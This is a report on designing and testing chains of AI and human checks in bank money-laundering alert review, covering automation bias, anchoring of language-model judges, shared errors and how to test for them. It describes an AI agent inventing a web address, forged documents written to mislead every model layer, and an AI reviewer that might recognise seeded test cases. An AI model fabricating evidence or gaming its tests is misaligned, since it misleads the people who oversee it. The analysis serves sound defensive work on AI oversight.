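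When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they named a closely related law and the least when they were clearly irrelevant. A plausible innocent explanation for a payment may likewise be more dangerous than an absurd one. The study compared two kinds of AI help, so it can't show how many people would have made the same mistake without AI. The participants were ordinary users reporting posts, not trained moderators.

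Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made an identification before seeing the AI's advice. Members of the American public then switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check carefully.

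Professional analysts might therefore resist wrong advice better than these volunteers, although the radiologists didn't. But the experiments made errors unusually common. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and on half of the illegal posts, compared with 0.2% of the closures in the payment example. Staying alert for an error that rare is probably harder. Controlled experiments with money-laundering reviewers would help, but published ones are hard to find.

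### What security analysts changed

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts at a university security centre who used an AI agent to investigate alerts and draft reports, and it covers 108 alerts from 2026. The median similarity between the AI's draft and the analyst's final report was 96.7%, compared with about 50% for a report written from scratch. But analysts kept the AI's verdict in only 67% of cases, so reusing its text didn't always mean accepting its judgement. The table shows the analysts' final verdicts; some of the figures are calculated from the study's counts.

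| AI's draft verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38 alerts) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40 alerts) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30 alerts) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts added knowledge of their own. Fifteen of the 26 alerts they changed from uncertain to benign came from one rule about a tunnelling service. The agent treated the traffic as unusual, but the analysts knew that students often set up such connections. One analyst also asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had invented it.

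Of the analysts' 36 changes to the agent's verdicts, 34 made the verdict less serious, and none overturned a "benign" verdict. All 38 benign verdicts may have been correct, but nobody checked them independently. The study shows that experienced analysts can correct an AI that is too suspicious, but it gives no evidence that they would notice if the AI wrongly closed an alert. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the agent, and knew that it was experimental and that they used it at their own risk. They may check less carefully once managers approve it.

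### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people who judged criminal cases from witness statements. In one of the three cases, the AI's assessment contradicted the evidence. In that case, 66.2% of the people who made a judgement before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

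But the advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answers. Only 43.2% were then right, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's view from the start, a difference that could be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found almost no difference between the two groups, with 31.3% and 29.5% getting all three misleading cases right.

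Few people simply adopted the AI's wrong answer. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who judged first did so, while 32 ended up choosing a "medium" probability of guilt. An alert system could escalate an alert whenever the reviewer is unsure. If reviewers have to choose between closing and escalating, some who are unsure will probably close the alert.

Agudo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on choosing healthier food, in which people who judged before seeing the advice did follow wrong advice less often. So judging first may help in some tasks, but it takes time. If reviewers lost the 45 seconds per alert that *ContextBuddy* saved, 18,022 alerts would take about 225 more hours.

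### A second person for disagreements

A bank could instead keep the first judgement and stop the reviewer from revising it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a design of this kind in *Beyond AI advice*, using ten existing datasets, mostly on medical diagnosis and detecting false or misleading content. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. This design was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving the AI's advice to one person.

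The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When a person and the AI disagreed in these cases, people who received the AI's advice accepted it only 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the new design did 11.9 points worse. People who received wrong advice that contradicted their own judgement rejected it 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead a fresh reviewer too, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's explanation of shared errors.

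In the illustrative bank, a reviewer working alone would disagree with the AI on 1,830 alerts. If a second reviewer with the same error rates decided those alerts independently, the bank would recover about 26 crimes and reopen about 180 innocent alerts. That is twice as many crimes as the reviewer who saw the recommendation would recover, with the same number of innocent alerts reopened. But if the second reviewer rejected only 47% of the wrong closures, the bank would recover about 15 crimes.

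In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person had to decide 20% to 49% of cases. At the illustrative bank, that share would be only about 10%, but the first reviewer would also have to work without the AI's recommendation.

Rotating reviewers is cheaper, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. It might stop one person's habits from shaping every decision about a customer. But if each new reviewer sees the same recommendation, it will anchor them all. Each reviewer must also spend time learning the case.

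### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another remedy is to let the AI do the searching but hide its conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested nine kinds of AI help for people checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. The main comparison used the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people without help were right 69.3% of the time.

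Showing people search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time. They did better than people without help when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to as much as 86% if the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than without help if it was wrong. Showing them two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed. Sekwenz and colleagues found a different result, but they compared opposing arguments with a single recommendation, not with people working alone.

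Once the group had gained practice, showing evidence alone no longer made a measurable difference on the hardest sentences. People without help were now right on 82.7% of the full set, up from 75.1%. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the practised group less accurate. A bank that tests an interface on new staff should therefore test it again once they have experience.

Hiding the verdict can also slow people down when it would have been right. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides took a median of 236 seconds when the AI was right, compared with 204 for those who saw one suggestion. They answered correctly slightly less often (82.0% against 86.7%), though the gap could be due to chance. If these rates held elsewhere, showing one suggestion would produce more correct answers overall whenever the AI was right more than about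 86% of the time. A bank's AI may easily exceed that on closures, so the case for hiding the verdict depends on how much worse a missed crime is than a needless review.

Evidence also has to be easy to check. At the university security centre, analysts hardly used the agent while it reported its findings only as text. After the developers added screenshots of the original sources, analysts used it on nearly half of all alerts over the last four weeks. The screenshots let them confirm that a lookup had happened without repeating it, and the three main users estimated that the agent saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time. But a screenshot doesn't show what the agent failed to look up. On 12 alerts, its searches for details such as the user or device found nothing, and the analysts filled the gaps by hand.

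### Requiring a reason for closing an alert

Many banks ask analysts to explain a closure, and a written reason helps an auditor. There is less evidence that it prevents mistakes. Everyone in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment had to explain which parts of the law applied and quote evidence from the post, yet most of those who saw a wrong suggestion still chose the wrong law. Neither kind of AI help improved the quality of the explanations. The experiment had no group that could skip the explanation, so it can't rule out that the requirement prevented some errors.

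The order of the steps may matter, because participants chose a law before explaining their choice, which let them justify a decision they had already made. This is even easier when an AI drafts the reason. At the security centre, analysts filed the agent's text word for word on 35 of the 108 alerts.

A bank should also avoid requiring reviewers to give a reason only when they disagree with the AI. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that this extra effort would reduce corrections. If closing an alert takes as much writing as escalating it, reviewers have less reason to agree to save time. But even one extra minute per closure would add about 300 hours across the 18,022 alerts in the example.

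## What makes a second layer more independent of the first?

A second layer repeats fewer of the first layer's mistakes if it checks facts that the first layer lacked and decides before it sees the first layer's score. A model from another developer can also help, but less reliably, and only if it is good at the task. Separate data feeds address a different problem, a single fault that disables both layers at once.

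| What the layers share | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same records | Have the second layer fetch new ones | Fairly good, mostly from security alerts |
| The first layer's score | Hide it until the second layer has decided | Good for language models |
| The same model family | Use another developer's model | Mixed |
| The same training labels | Train the second layer on separately investigated cases | Almost none |
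| The same policy text | Have different people turn it into instructions | Almost none |
| The same data feed or cloud service | Give each layer its own | Long experience in engineering, few figures for AI |
| Text written by an outsider | Rely on records the outsider can't write | Very little |

### New facts and a hidden score

New evidence probably matters most, because only it can distinguish cases that look identical in the first layer's records. For the trading company, that evidence might be a customs record or a call to the supplier.

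The security test by Tsegai and colleagues gives an idea of how many shared errors come from poor investigation. All five standard approaches dismissed the same 26 attack alerts, but AIDA, the redesigned agent with a separate challenger and judge, escalated 23 of them using the same GPT-4.1 model. Under the standard approaches, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations included a search that found nothing, depending on the approach. With AIDA, ten did, and those ten included four of its seven misses. Better searching doesn't explain all of the improvement, since AIDA also had new instructions for handling empty searches.

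The agents tended to dismiss attack alerts when their searches found nothing, so searching the same logs again is a poor substitute for new evidence. A reviewer whose search finds nothing should try another source, such as the staff directory, or leave the alert open.

Showing the second layer the first layer's score can badly skew its judgment, and hiding the score has little downside. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight language models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In some runs, the prompt included a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in those runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points.

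The researchers found a similar effect in real data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of 441 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those labels when it didn't see them, but only 11.3% when the prompt included the wrong label and described the message as a repeat attempt. Calling the message a revision without showing the label made almost no difference.

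Warning the model to ignore the earlier verdict worked only sometimes. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the warning prevented this drop. But the warning didn't reduce the bias when the model scored a text from 0 to 5, and asking it to reason step by step increased the bias. Removing the first layer's score is safer, just as it can help to hide a recommendation from a human reviewer.

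A flag-and-clear chain can't fully hide the first layer's judgment from the reviewer, because every item in the queue has been flagged. A bank can weaken this hint by mixing in some unflagged payments. It can also hide the first layer's score but show which rule raised the alert, which helps the reviewer choose what to check. Software can compare the score with the reviewer's decision afterwards, so the bank can still use the score.

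Hiding too much information from the reviewer can make it worse at finding errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of software work and asked several models to find them. Without the original request, the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 37.2% to 29.8% on code, perhaps because it couldn't tell what the code was supposed to do, but rose from 15.4% to 25.8% on presentation scripts. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. A sensible compromise is to hide the first layer's conclusions from the reviewer but show it the facts of the case.

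### Separate labels and separate readings of the policy

Two models trained on the same analysts' decisions can learn the same mistakes, even if different companies build them. Splitting the old cases between them at random doesn't solve this, because both halves contain the analysts' usual mistakes. The second model needs training cases that other investigators have examined from scratch, without seeing the original decision. Examining 5,000 cases at 20 minutes each would take one person about a year, and thorough investigations would take longer.

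No published experiment seems to have measured how much this would reduce shared errors in fraud or money-laundering systems. Research on language models offers only hints. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes preference leakage, a problem that can arise when the model that judges an answer is related to the model that produced the training data. Goel and colleagues found that when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, much of the benefit depends on the two models knowing different things. So the strong model doesn't simply copy the weaker one, but this doesn't show how many of the weaker model's mistakes it picks up.

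A shared policy can cause the same trouble, such as when it treats any supplier's invoice as enough to explain a large foreign transfer. The bank could have two teams separately turn the policy into instructions, then compare the decisions each version produces on the same cases. Disagreements would reveal passages that the teams understood differently.

This wouldn't correct a wrong rule that both teams understood perfectly. For that, someone has to ask whether the customer's business is real, as well as whether the file meets the policy. But a reviewer that departs from the written policy is harder to defend to an auditor and may treat similar customers differently. This remedy doesn't seem to have been tested in published work, so its benefit is again a matter of judgement.

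### When a different model pays

Another developer's model is most useful when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models solve problems and check one another's solutions. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all answers that were right. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

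Models gained most from a checker from another model family and least from checking their own work. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Gains were larger for mathematics and logic puzzles than for questions about science or society, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. Comparing a date of birth with a sanctions list is closer to a logic puzzle. Judging the purpose of a payment depends more on knowledge, so a different model may add less there.

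In Song's experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced all the work under review. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7%), while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from Google, did no better than Claude Opus 4.6 despite coming from another developer.

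A different model also makes its own mistakes. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewers claimed that real tools or features didn't exist. A fraud reviewer might similarly distrust a payment service launched after its training ended. The 9% is a rough estimate because it comes from an unvalidated keyword search.

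The mixed pair found more errors because Song counted everything either model found. In a flag-and-clear chain, GPT-5.4 could not have added the 29 errors the first model missed.

Whether diversity improves a flag-and-clear chain depends on how much accuracy the bank loses by choosing it. In the payment example, the first layer flags 800 of 1,000 crimes and 19,980 innocent payments. The table compares three possible reviewers of those flags, using the joint-error formula given earlier and invented error rates.

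| Reviewer | Crimes missed if it worked alone | Innocent payments suspected if it worked alone | Correlation r | Flagged crimes upheld (of 800) | Innocent payments still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, accurate | 20% | 2% | 0.5 | 720 | 10,200 |
| Different, equally accurate | 20% | 2% | 0.1 | 656 | 2,360 |
| Different, weaker | 40% | 4% | 0.1 | 500 | 3,540 |

Replacing the similar reviewer with an equally accurate but different one clears about 7,800 more innocent payments and misses 64 more crimes, or about 120 more innocent payments cleared for each additional crime missed. Many banks would accept that, especially if their staff can't investigate 10,000 false alarms. The weaker reviewer clears about 6,700 more innocent payments than the similar one but misses 220 more crimes, or about 30 more payments cleared for each additional crime missed. A bank that mainly fears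 missed crimes would do better to keep the similar reviewer.

In the messaging data, GPT-4.1's judgement was fairly independent of the classifier's but no more accurate. Without seeing the old labels, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 mistakes but mislabelled 52 of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. If its decisions had replaced the classifier's, the company would have had four more errors.

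Choosing the best model from each developer doesn't guarantee diversity either. When Kohli reduced the panel of nine judges to the best one from each of seven developers, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The best judges tended to make mistakes on the same hard items.

### Faults that disable both layers

In engineering, a common-cause failure is a single event that disables several components meant to back each other up, such as a flood that stops both a pump and its spare. Engineers usually estimate the risk with the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute its popularity to IEC 61508, an international safety standard that covers it.

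Let *Q* be the probability that each layer fails, and let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a shared cause. Then:

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers events that disable both layers, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each layer fails 1% of the time and 10% of failures are shared, both fail at once about 0.11% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year. Without any shared cause, both would fail at once 0.01% of the time, or less than one hour a year.

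Adding layers barely helps while the shared cause remains. A third layer that depends on the same service would lower the chance that every layer fails from 0.108% to only 0.100%. Keeping two layers and halving the share of failures they have in common, to 5%, would lower it to 0.059%. A bank whose detector and reviewer run on the same cloud service should therefore consider moving one of them to a different service before buying a third model.

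In a flag-and-clear chain, separate data feeds help only if something compares them. At UBS Financial Services, a separate program that counted transfers at their source could have warned staff that some never reached the monitoring system. A bank also has to decide what happens to alerts when the reviewer stops working. Leaving them open creates a backlog, but closing them automatically means missing any crimes among them.

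The beta-factor model suits outages and bad data feeds because they are distinct events that can affect every layer at once. Engineers can also list the likely causes and estimate β from past faults. The beta-factor model is less suited to errors of judgement, because a difficult payment may cause errors in only two models out of three, and how often the models fail together depends on the mix of cases, which criminals can change.

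Kohli's panel shows how far off the model can be. If β is set to match how often pairs of judges were wrong together, the model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 165 of the 1,000 items, but they were all wrong on 51. The model overestimates because it treats every shared error as common to the whole panel.

### When an outsider writes the evidence

A forged invoice or a carefully worded message can also be a common cause of error, because it may mislead every model that reads it. Unlike an ordinary hard case, it is designed to deceive. Two models that rarely make the same mistakes on everyday payments may still both accept the same false document, so their usual error correlation is a poor guide to this risk.

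If either of two layers can stop a harmful item, and each misses 5% of harmful items for unrelated reasons, 0.25% will get past both. If another 1% of harmful items contain text that misleads both layers, the joint miss rate rises to about 1.25%, five times as high. An attacker has an easier task in a flag-and-clear chain, because misleading either layer is enough.

The most promising defence is to keep outsiders' text away from at least one layer. Messages can't manipulate a detector that uses only amounts, dates and the age of the account, although criminals can still adapt their payments to avoid it. The reviewer can read messages and invoices but treat them as claims to check. A bank could escalate an alert because of such text but never close one on that text alone. A supplier's entry in an official company register, which the bank looks up itself, is better evidence than a link in a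 customer's message.

Limiting what the reviewing model can do also helps. If the model that reads outside text can only recommend closing a flag, and separate software checks that the required records exist, a successful deception does less damage. Separate roles like AIDA's help less because they all read the same text. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review of high-impact decisions, but a convincing forgery can mislead a person too, so a human reviewer still needs a source the forger doesn't control.

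Refusing to close alerts on the basis of customers' own documents would leave more honest customers under suspicion, because many of them have no other way to explain a payment. There is also little evidence on how much protection such defences provide in fraud or money-laundering work. Measuring it would require testing the layers on the same deceptive documents.

### More layers, less responsibility

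Extra reviews can add cost without adding independence. In Song's experiment, a second round of review in the same session had an F1 score of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a single review in a fresh session. In an earlier pilot that Song describes, AI models acted as worker, verifier and director. The later models could see the earlier conclusions and simply confirmed them.

Each layer can also make people less careful about the others. The team that runs the detector may tolerate more errors because a reviewer comes next, while the reviewer's team may assume a low-scoring alert is probably harmless. A bank can counter this by giving one manager responsibility for the crimes the whole chain misses and the authority to change both layers. That manager also needs to know which services, data and training labels the layers share, which may be hard to find out if outside vendors supply the layers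 and treat those details as trade secrets.

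## How can a chain of AI controls be tested?

The most direct test of a chain is to run known crimes through all of its layers and count how many are still flagged at the end. Banks more often test each layer separately. Separate tests don't show how often both layers make the same mistake. A test of the reviewer also covers only alerts, so it can't reveal crimes that the detector never flagged.

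Weak testing can also miss a faulty reviewer. In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. According to the OCC's *Consent Order*, the bank's automated triage system closed a very high percentage of all alerts. Flaws in its logic, data and methodology led it to close some that needed further review. The internal auditor found no weaknesses in the programme and didn't effectively test its high-risk areas. The OCC ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant to search its records for unreported suspicious activity. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the OCC doesn't say how many alerts the system wrongly closed.

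### Re-examining closed alerts

Escalated alerts are reviewed again, so the mistakes that nobody will notice are among the closed alerts. In *AML Quality Assurance*, written for a company that sells AI agents for alert review, Berkovic therefore advises banks to check a sample of closed alerts.

In the million-payment example, the AI reviewer wrongly closes 40 of 18,022 alerts, or 0.22%. An employee who re-examines 300 random closures will find no mistake about half the time.

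A sample with no errors still sets an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of closures is wrong, the chance of finding no error in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n checks without an error, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 checks, the limit is about 1%.

An error rate of 1% would mean 180 wrong closures. The reviewer upheld 760 crimes, so if it also closed 180, it upheld only 81% of the crimes it reviewed. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 closures wouldn't rule that out. Even if the bank re-examined half of all closures, its estimate of the 40 lost crimes would be uncertain by about 12 in either direction.

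Many banks check a fixed percentage of closed alerts, such as 5%. Berkovic objects that precision depends on the number of checks, so 5% is too little for 200 alerts and wasteful for 500,000. Ten checks are too few, but 25,000 may not be wasteful when errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.22%, they would find only about 55 mistakes.

A bank can find more mistakes by checking the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrong closures are among the 2,000 that the AI was least sure about. Checking 1,000 of these would uncover about 15. But the AI was confident about the other ten, and the bank needs a random sample of the remaining closures to have any chance of finding them. Berkovic recommends reporting the results of random and risk-based samples separately, because a combined error rate would be meaningless.

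The people who re-examine closures make mistakes too. If they wrongly suspect 1% of innocent alerts, then in a sample of 1,000 they will wrongly report about ten mistakes, along with about two real ones. A second investigator should therefore examine every closure that the first one disputes. Neither should see the original decision, since people tend to be swayed by a recommendation. Berkovic suggests setting aside some alerts for blind re-investigation and never using them to tune the AI.

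Investigators should also check whether the reviewer dealt with the reason for the alert. At UBS Financial Services, staff escalated one alert because a customer in Mexico seemed to be passing money straight through an account. According to FinCEN, the reviewer did no meaningful analysis of that activity.

A sample for testing the chain has to come from the detector's own records, because a list of finished reviews may be incomplete. Berkovic describes how a new employee at Canaccord Genuity, a broker that FinCEN fined $80 million in March 2026, shortened a daily report of 50,000 lines with filters found by trial and error. Reviewers never saw the lines the filters removed, so a sample of reviewed items would have missed them.

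### Looking at payments nobody flagged

A bank that investigates only flagged payments will overestimate the share of crime its detector catches. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, so many of the cases the test missed stay hidden.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

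| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so each cancer they found in that group represents ten. Correcting for all the patients who had no biopsy changes the estimate to 67 of about 117 cancers, or 57%.

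The corrected figure depends heavily on those five cancers. If the doctors had found two, it would be 77%, and with one, 87%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study reported that a test for a virus linked to cervical cancer had a sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered this to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 missed cases and estimated a sensitivity of 65%. With 25 or 40 missed cases, the estimate would have changed by only about three percentage points. A bank should therefore plan its sample around the number of missed crimes it expects to find.

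A random sample of ordinary traffic contains very few missed crimes. In the payment example, 200 of the 979,220 unflagged payments are crimes, or about one in 4,900, so a random sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none. If investigators find one, the bank will correctly estimate that its detector catches 80% of crimes. If they find two, the estimate will be 67%. If they find none, which happens 36% of the time, the estimate will be 100%.

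Better statistical methods can't make up for missing cases. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, tested two new corrections that give more weight to the kinds of patients doctors rarely examine. Both performed about as well as existing methods. But 10% or 40% of the simulated patients had the disease, and the researchers discarded any data set with no missed cases, which is the kind a bank would often get.

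Banks usually look just below the flagging threshold instead, where missed crimes should be more common. In below-the-line testing, staff lower the threshold and investigate a sample of the extra alerts. Deloitte's *Optimizing rule-based transaction monitoring systems* describes this as a way to decide whether the threshold needs to change. A companion test raises the threshold. Abrigo, a software vendor, gives the example of a bank that flags wire transfers of $50,000 or more. Staff raise the limit to $100,000 in a test and review a sample of the alerts to see whether the activity is truly suspicious.

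In the earlier example of a looser first layer, the lower threshold added 30,070 alerts, 100 of which concerned crimes. That is about one in 300, so checking one of these alerts is about 16 times as likely to find a crime as checking a random unflagged payment. A sample of 3,000 of them would include about ten crimes. The bank would then estimate that 100 crimes lie just below the original threshold, give or take about 60.

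Below-the-line testing won't find the other 100 missed crimes, which are spread over nearly 950,000 payments that look ordinary. Oracle, which also sells monitoring software, points out that banks test each scenario separately. A customer who stays just below five different thresholds may be more suspicious than one who crosses a single threshold, but when the tests are separate, investigators have no reason to connect the five.

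Releasing a random share of blocked payments and waiting for disputes, as described earlier for card fraud, won't reveal money laundering, because the people involved have no reason to complain.

### Planting known crimes

Seeding avoids the shortage of real crimes because the bank invents the cases. If staff plant 300 of them in the alert queue and the reviewer upholds 285, the reviewer's sensitivity is 95%, give or take 2.5 points. The bank would have to re-examine roughly 4,700 random closures to get an equally precise estimate.

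The margin of error of 2.5 points is right only if the 300 cases are independent. If staff made the cases by changing the names and amounts in ten templates, they tested the reviewer on only ten kinds of crime, and the real margin could be much wider.

To test the whole chain, staff have to plant test cases among incoming payments, because cases planted in the reviewer's queue test only the reviewer. Suppose staff plant 375 cases. If the detector flags 300 of them and the reviewer upholds 285 of those flags, the chain has caught 76% of the planted cases.

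Airports have long tested their security screeners in a similar way, called threat image projection. X-ray machines add pictures of bombs, guns and knives to the images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat and learn at once whether it was a test. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must have more training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) compared 1.2 million tests that used projected threat images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through a European airport. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item in a covert test.

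However, screeners detected 79% of the smuggled threats and a larger share of the projected ones. Likewise, a bank reviewer's score on seeded cases may not match the share of real crimes it catches. The score is safer to use for comparing two reviewers on the same cases.

Comparisons over time can mislead as well. Screeners' scores rose over the four years of the study, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Screeners also became harder to tell apart as more of them approached a perfect score. A basic comparison needed 93 projected images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six.

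An AI reviewer could learn its test much faster. Some designs look up similar past cases, so a seeded case left in the archive could reveal the answer to the next one. The bank should remove seeded cases from the archive and the training data after scoring them, and keep the list of right answers where the reviewer can't search.

Test cases can also be unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray and 8% of the images of bags.

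These flaws had little effect on the airport's overall results. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment with 83 screeners, in which threats were easier to spot when they lined up badly with the other items. The paper estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

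The effect on an AI reviewer could be larger, because software can detect patterns that people overlook, such as account numbers in an unusual format or customers with no records before the test. The bank could train a simple classifier to tell seeded alerts from real ones. If the classifier does this easily, the reviewer might too.

Staff can make more realistic cases by changing one fact in a real one, as Torres and colleagues do in their counterfactual checks. For example, they could add a payment to a high-risk company to a harmless alert, and the reviewer should then treat the alert as more suspicious. They could also delete the customer's file from a case of confirmed crime, and the reviewer should then report that evidence is missing and stop citing the file.

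Seeded cases can also change the performance they are meant to measure. People are worse at finding things they rarely see, and airports use projected threats partly to keep screeners alert. Human reviewers at a bank may likewise be more careful when they know some alerts are tests. An AI that judges each alert separately gets no such benefit.

The main limitation of seeded cases is that staff can plant only the kinds of crime they think of. Seeded cases don't replace checks on real closures, just as Buser and colleagues don't regard projected images as a replacement for covert tests.

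### Running both layers on the same payments

To count the errors that both layers make, a bank can run both in shadow mode on all its payments, including those the detector doesn't flag. Suppose there are 1,000 crimes, each layer catches 800, and 720 are caught by both. Then both layers miss 120.

| | Second layer suspects | Second layer doesn't suspect |
|---|---|---|
| First layer flags | 720 | 80 |
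| First layer doesn't flag | 80 | 120 |

Both layers miss 120 of the crimes, three times as many as they would if their errors were independent. The table also shows 80 crimes that the second layer could catch but would never receive in a flag-and-clear chain.

This test can be fairly cheap. At the 1.8 cents per payment that Tan and colleagues reported for their fraud agent, a million payments would cost about $18,000, though an agent that searches several databases for each payment would cost more. The bank should use the same wording for flagged and unflagged payments, since a reviewer told that "this payment triggered an alert" may be more likely to treat the payment as suspicious.

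The harder problem is that nobody knows about the 120 crimes that both layers missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, and they often use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. If the first catch contains n₁ animals, the second n₂, and m animals are in both, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

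For the two layers, this gives 800 × 800 / 720, or about 889 crimes. The layers found 880 between them, so by this estimate they missed only about nine, when they actually missed 120.

The formula fails because it assumes that the two layers catch crimes independently. Under that assumption, a large overlap means that few crimes are left to find. Here the overlap is large because the same crimes are easy for both layers to recognise, so the chain will appear safer the more blind spots the layers share.

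Statisticians can't fix this by choosing a better model for the same data. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that every candidate model relies to some extent on an assumption about how the samples depend on each other. The data can't confirm that assumption, because they leave out everything both samples missed.

A random sample solves the problem in principle. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) notes that the conditions for the method hold if one of the two sources is a random sample drawn without regard to the other. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, used this approach to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence. They took the recurrences that hospitals had reported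 and had specialists examine the records of 200 patients chosen at random. When the existing reports are accurate, the calculation is:

estimated total = cases already found + (new cases in the random sample / share sampled)

Ge and colleagues show that several existing sources can be treated as a single source, no matter how much they depend on each other. The bank can therefore combine its two layers, which together found 880 crimes. If investigators examine a random 5% of all payments and find six crimes that both layers missed, the layers missed an estimated 6/0.05 = 120 crimes in all, which brings the estimated total to 1,000.

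This estimate has no built-in bias, but it is uncertain by about 94 crimes in either direction. Examining the 50,000 payments in a 5% sample for 20 minutes each would also take one person about ten years. Ge and colleagues could use a much smaller sample because cancer returns in far more than one patient in a thousand. The estimate also assumes that all 880 are real crimes. If the layers also flagged innocent payments, the bank has to estimate what share of the flags are correct, which Ge and colleagues do with the same random sample.

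Most banks will have to use a smaller table of crimes they learned about in other ways, such as through customers' complaints, police requests or other banks. These crimes aren't typical, because somebody noticed them. But their selection doesn't depend on what the bank's own detector flagged, so they can still reveal shared blind spots.

### Breaking the chain on purpose

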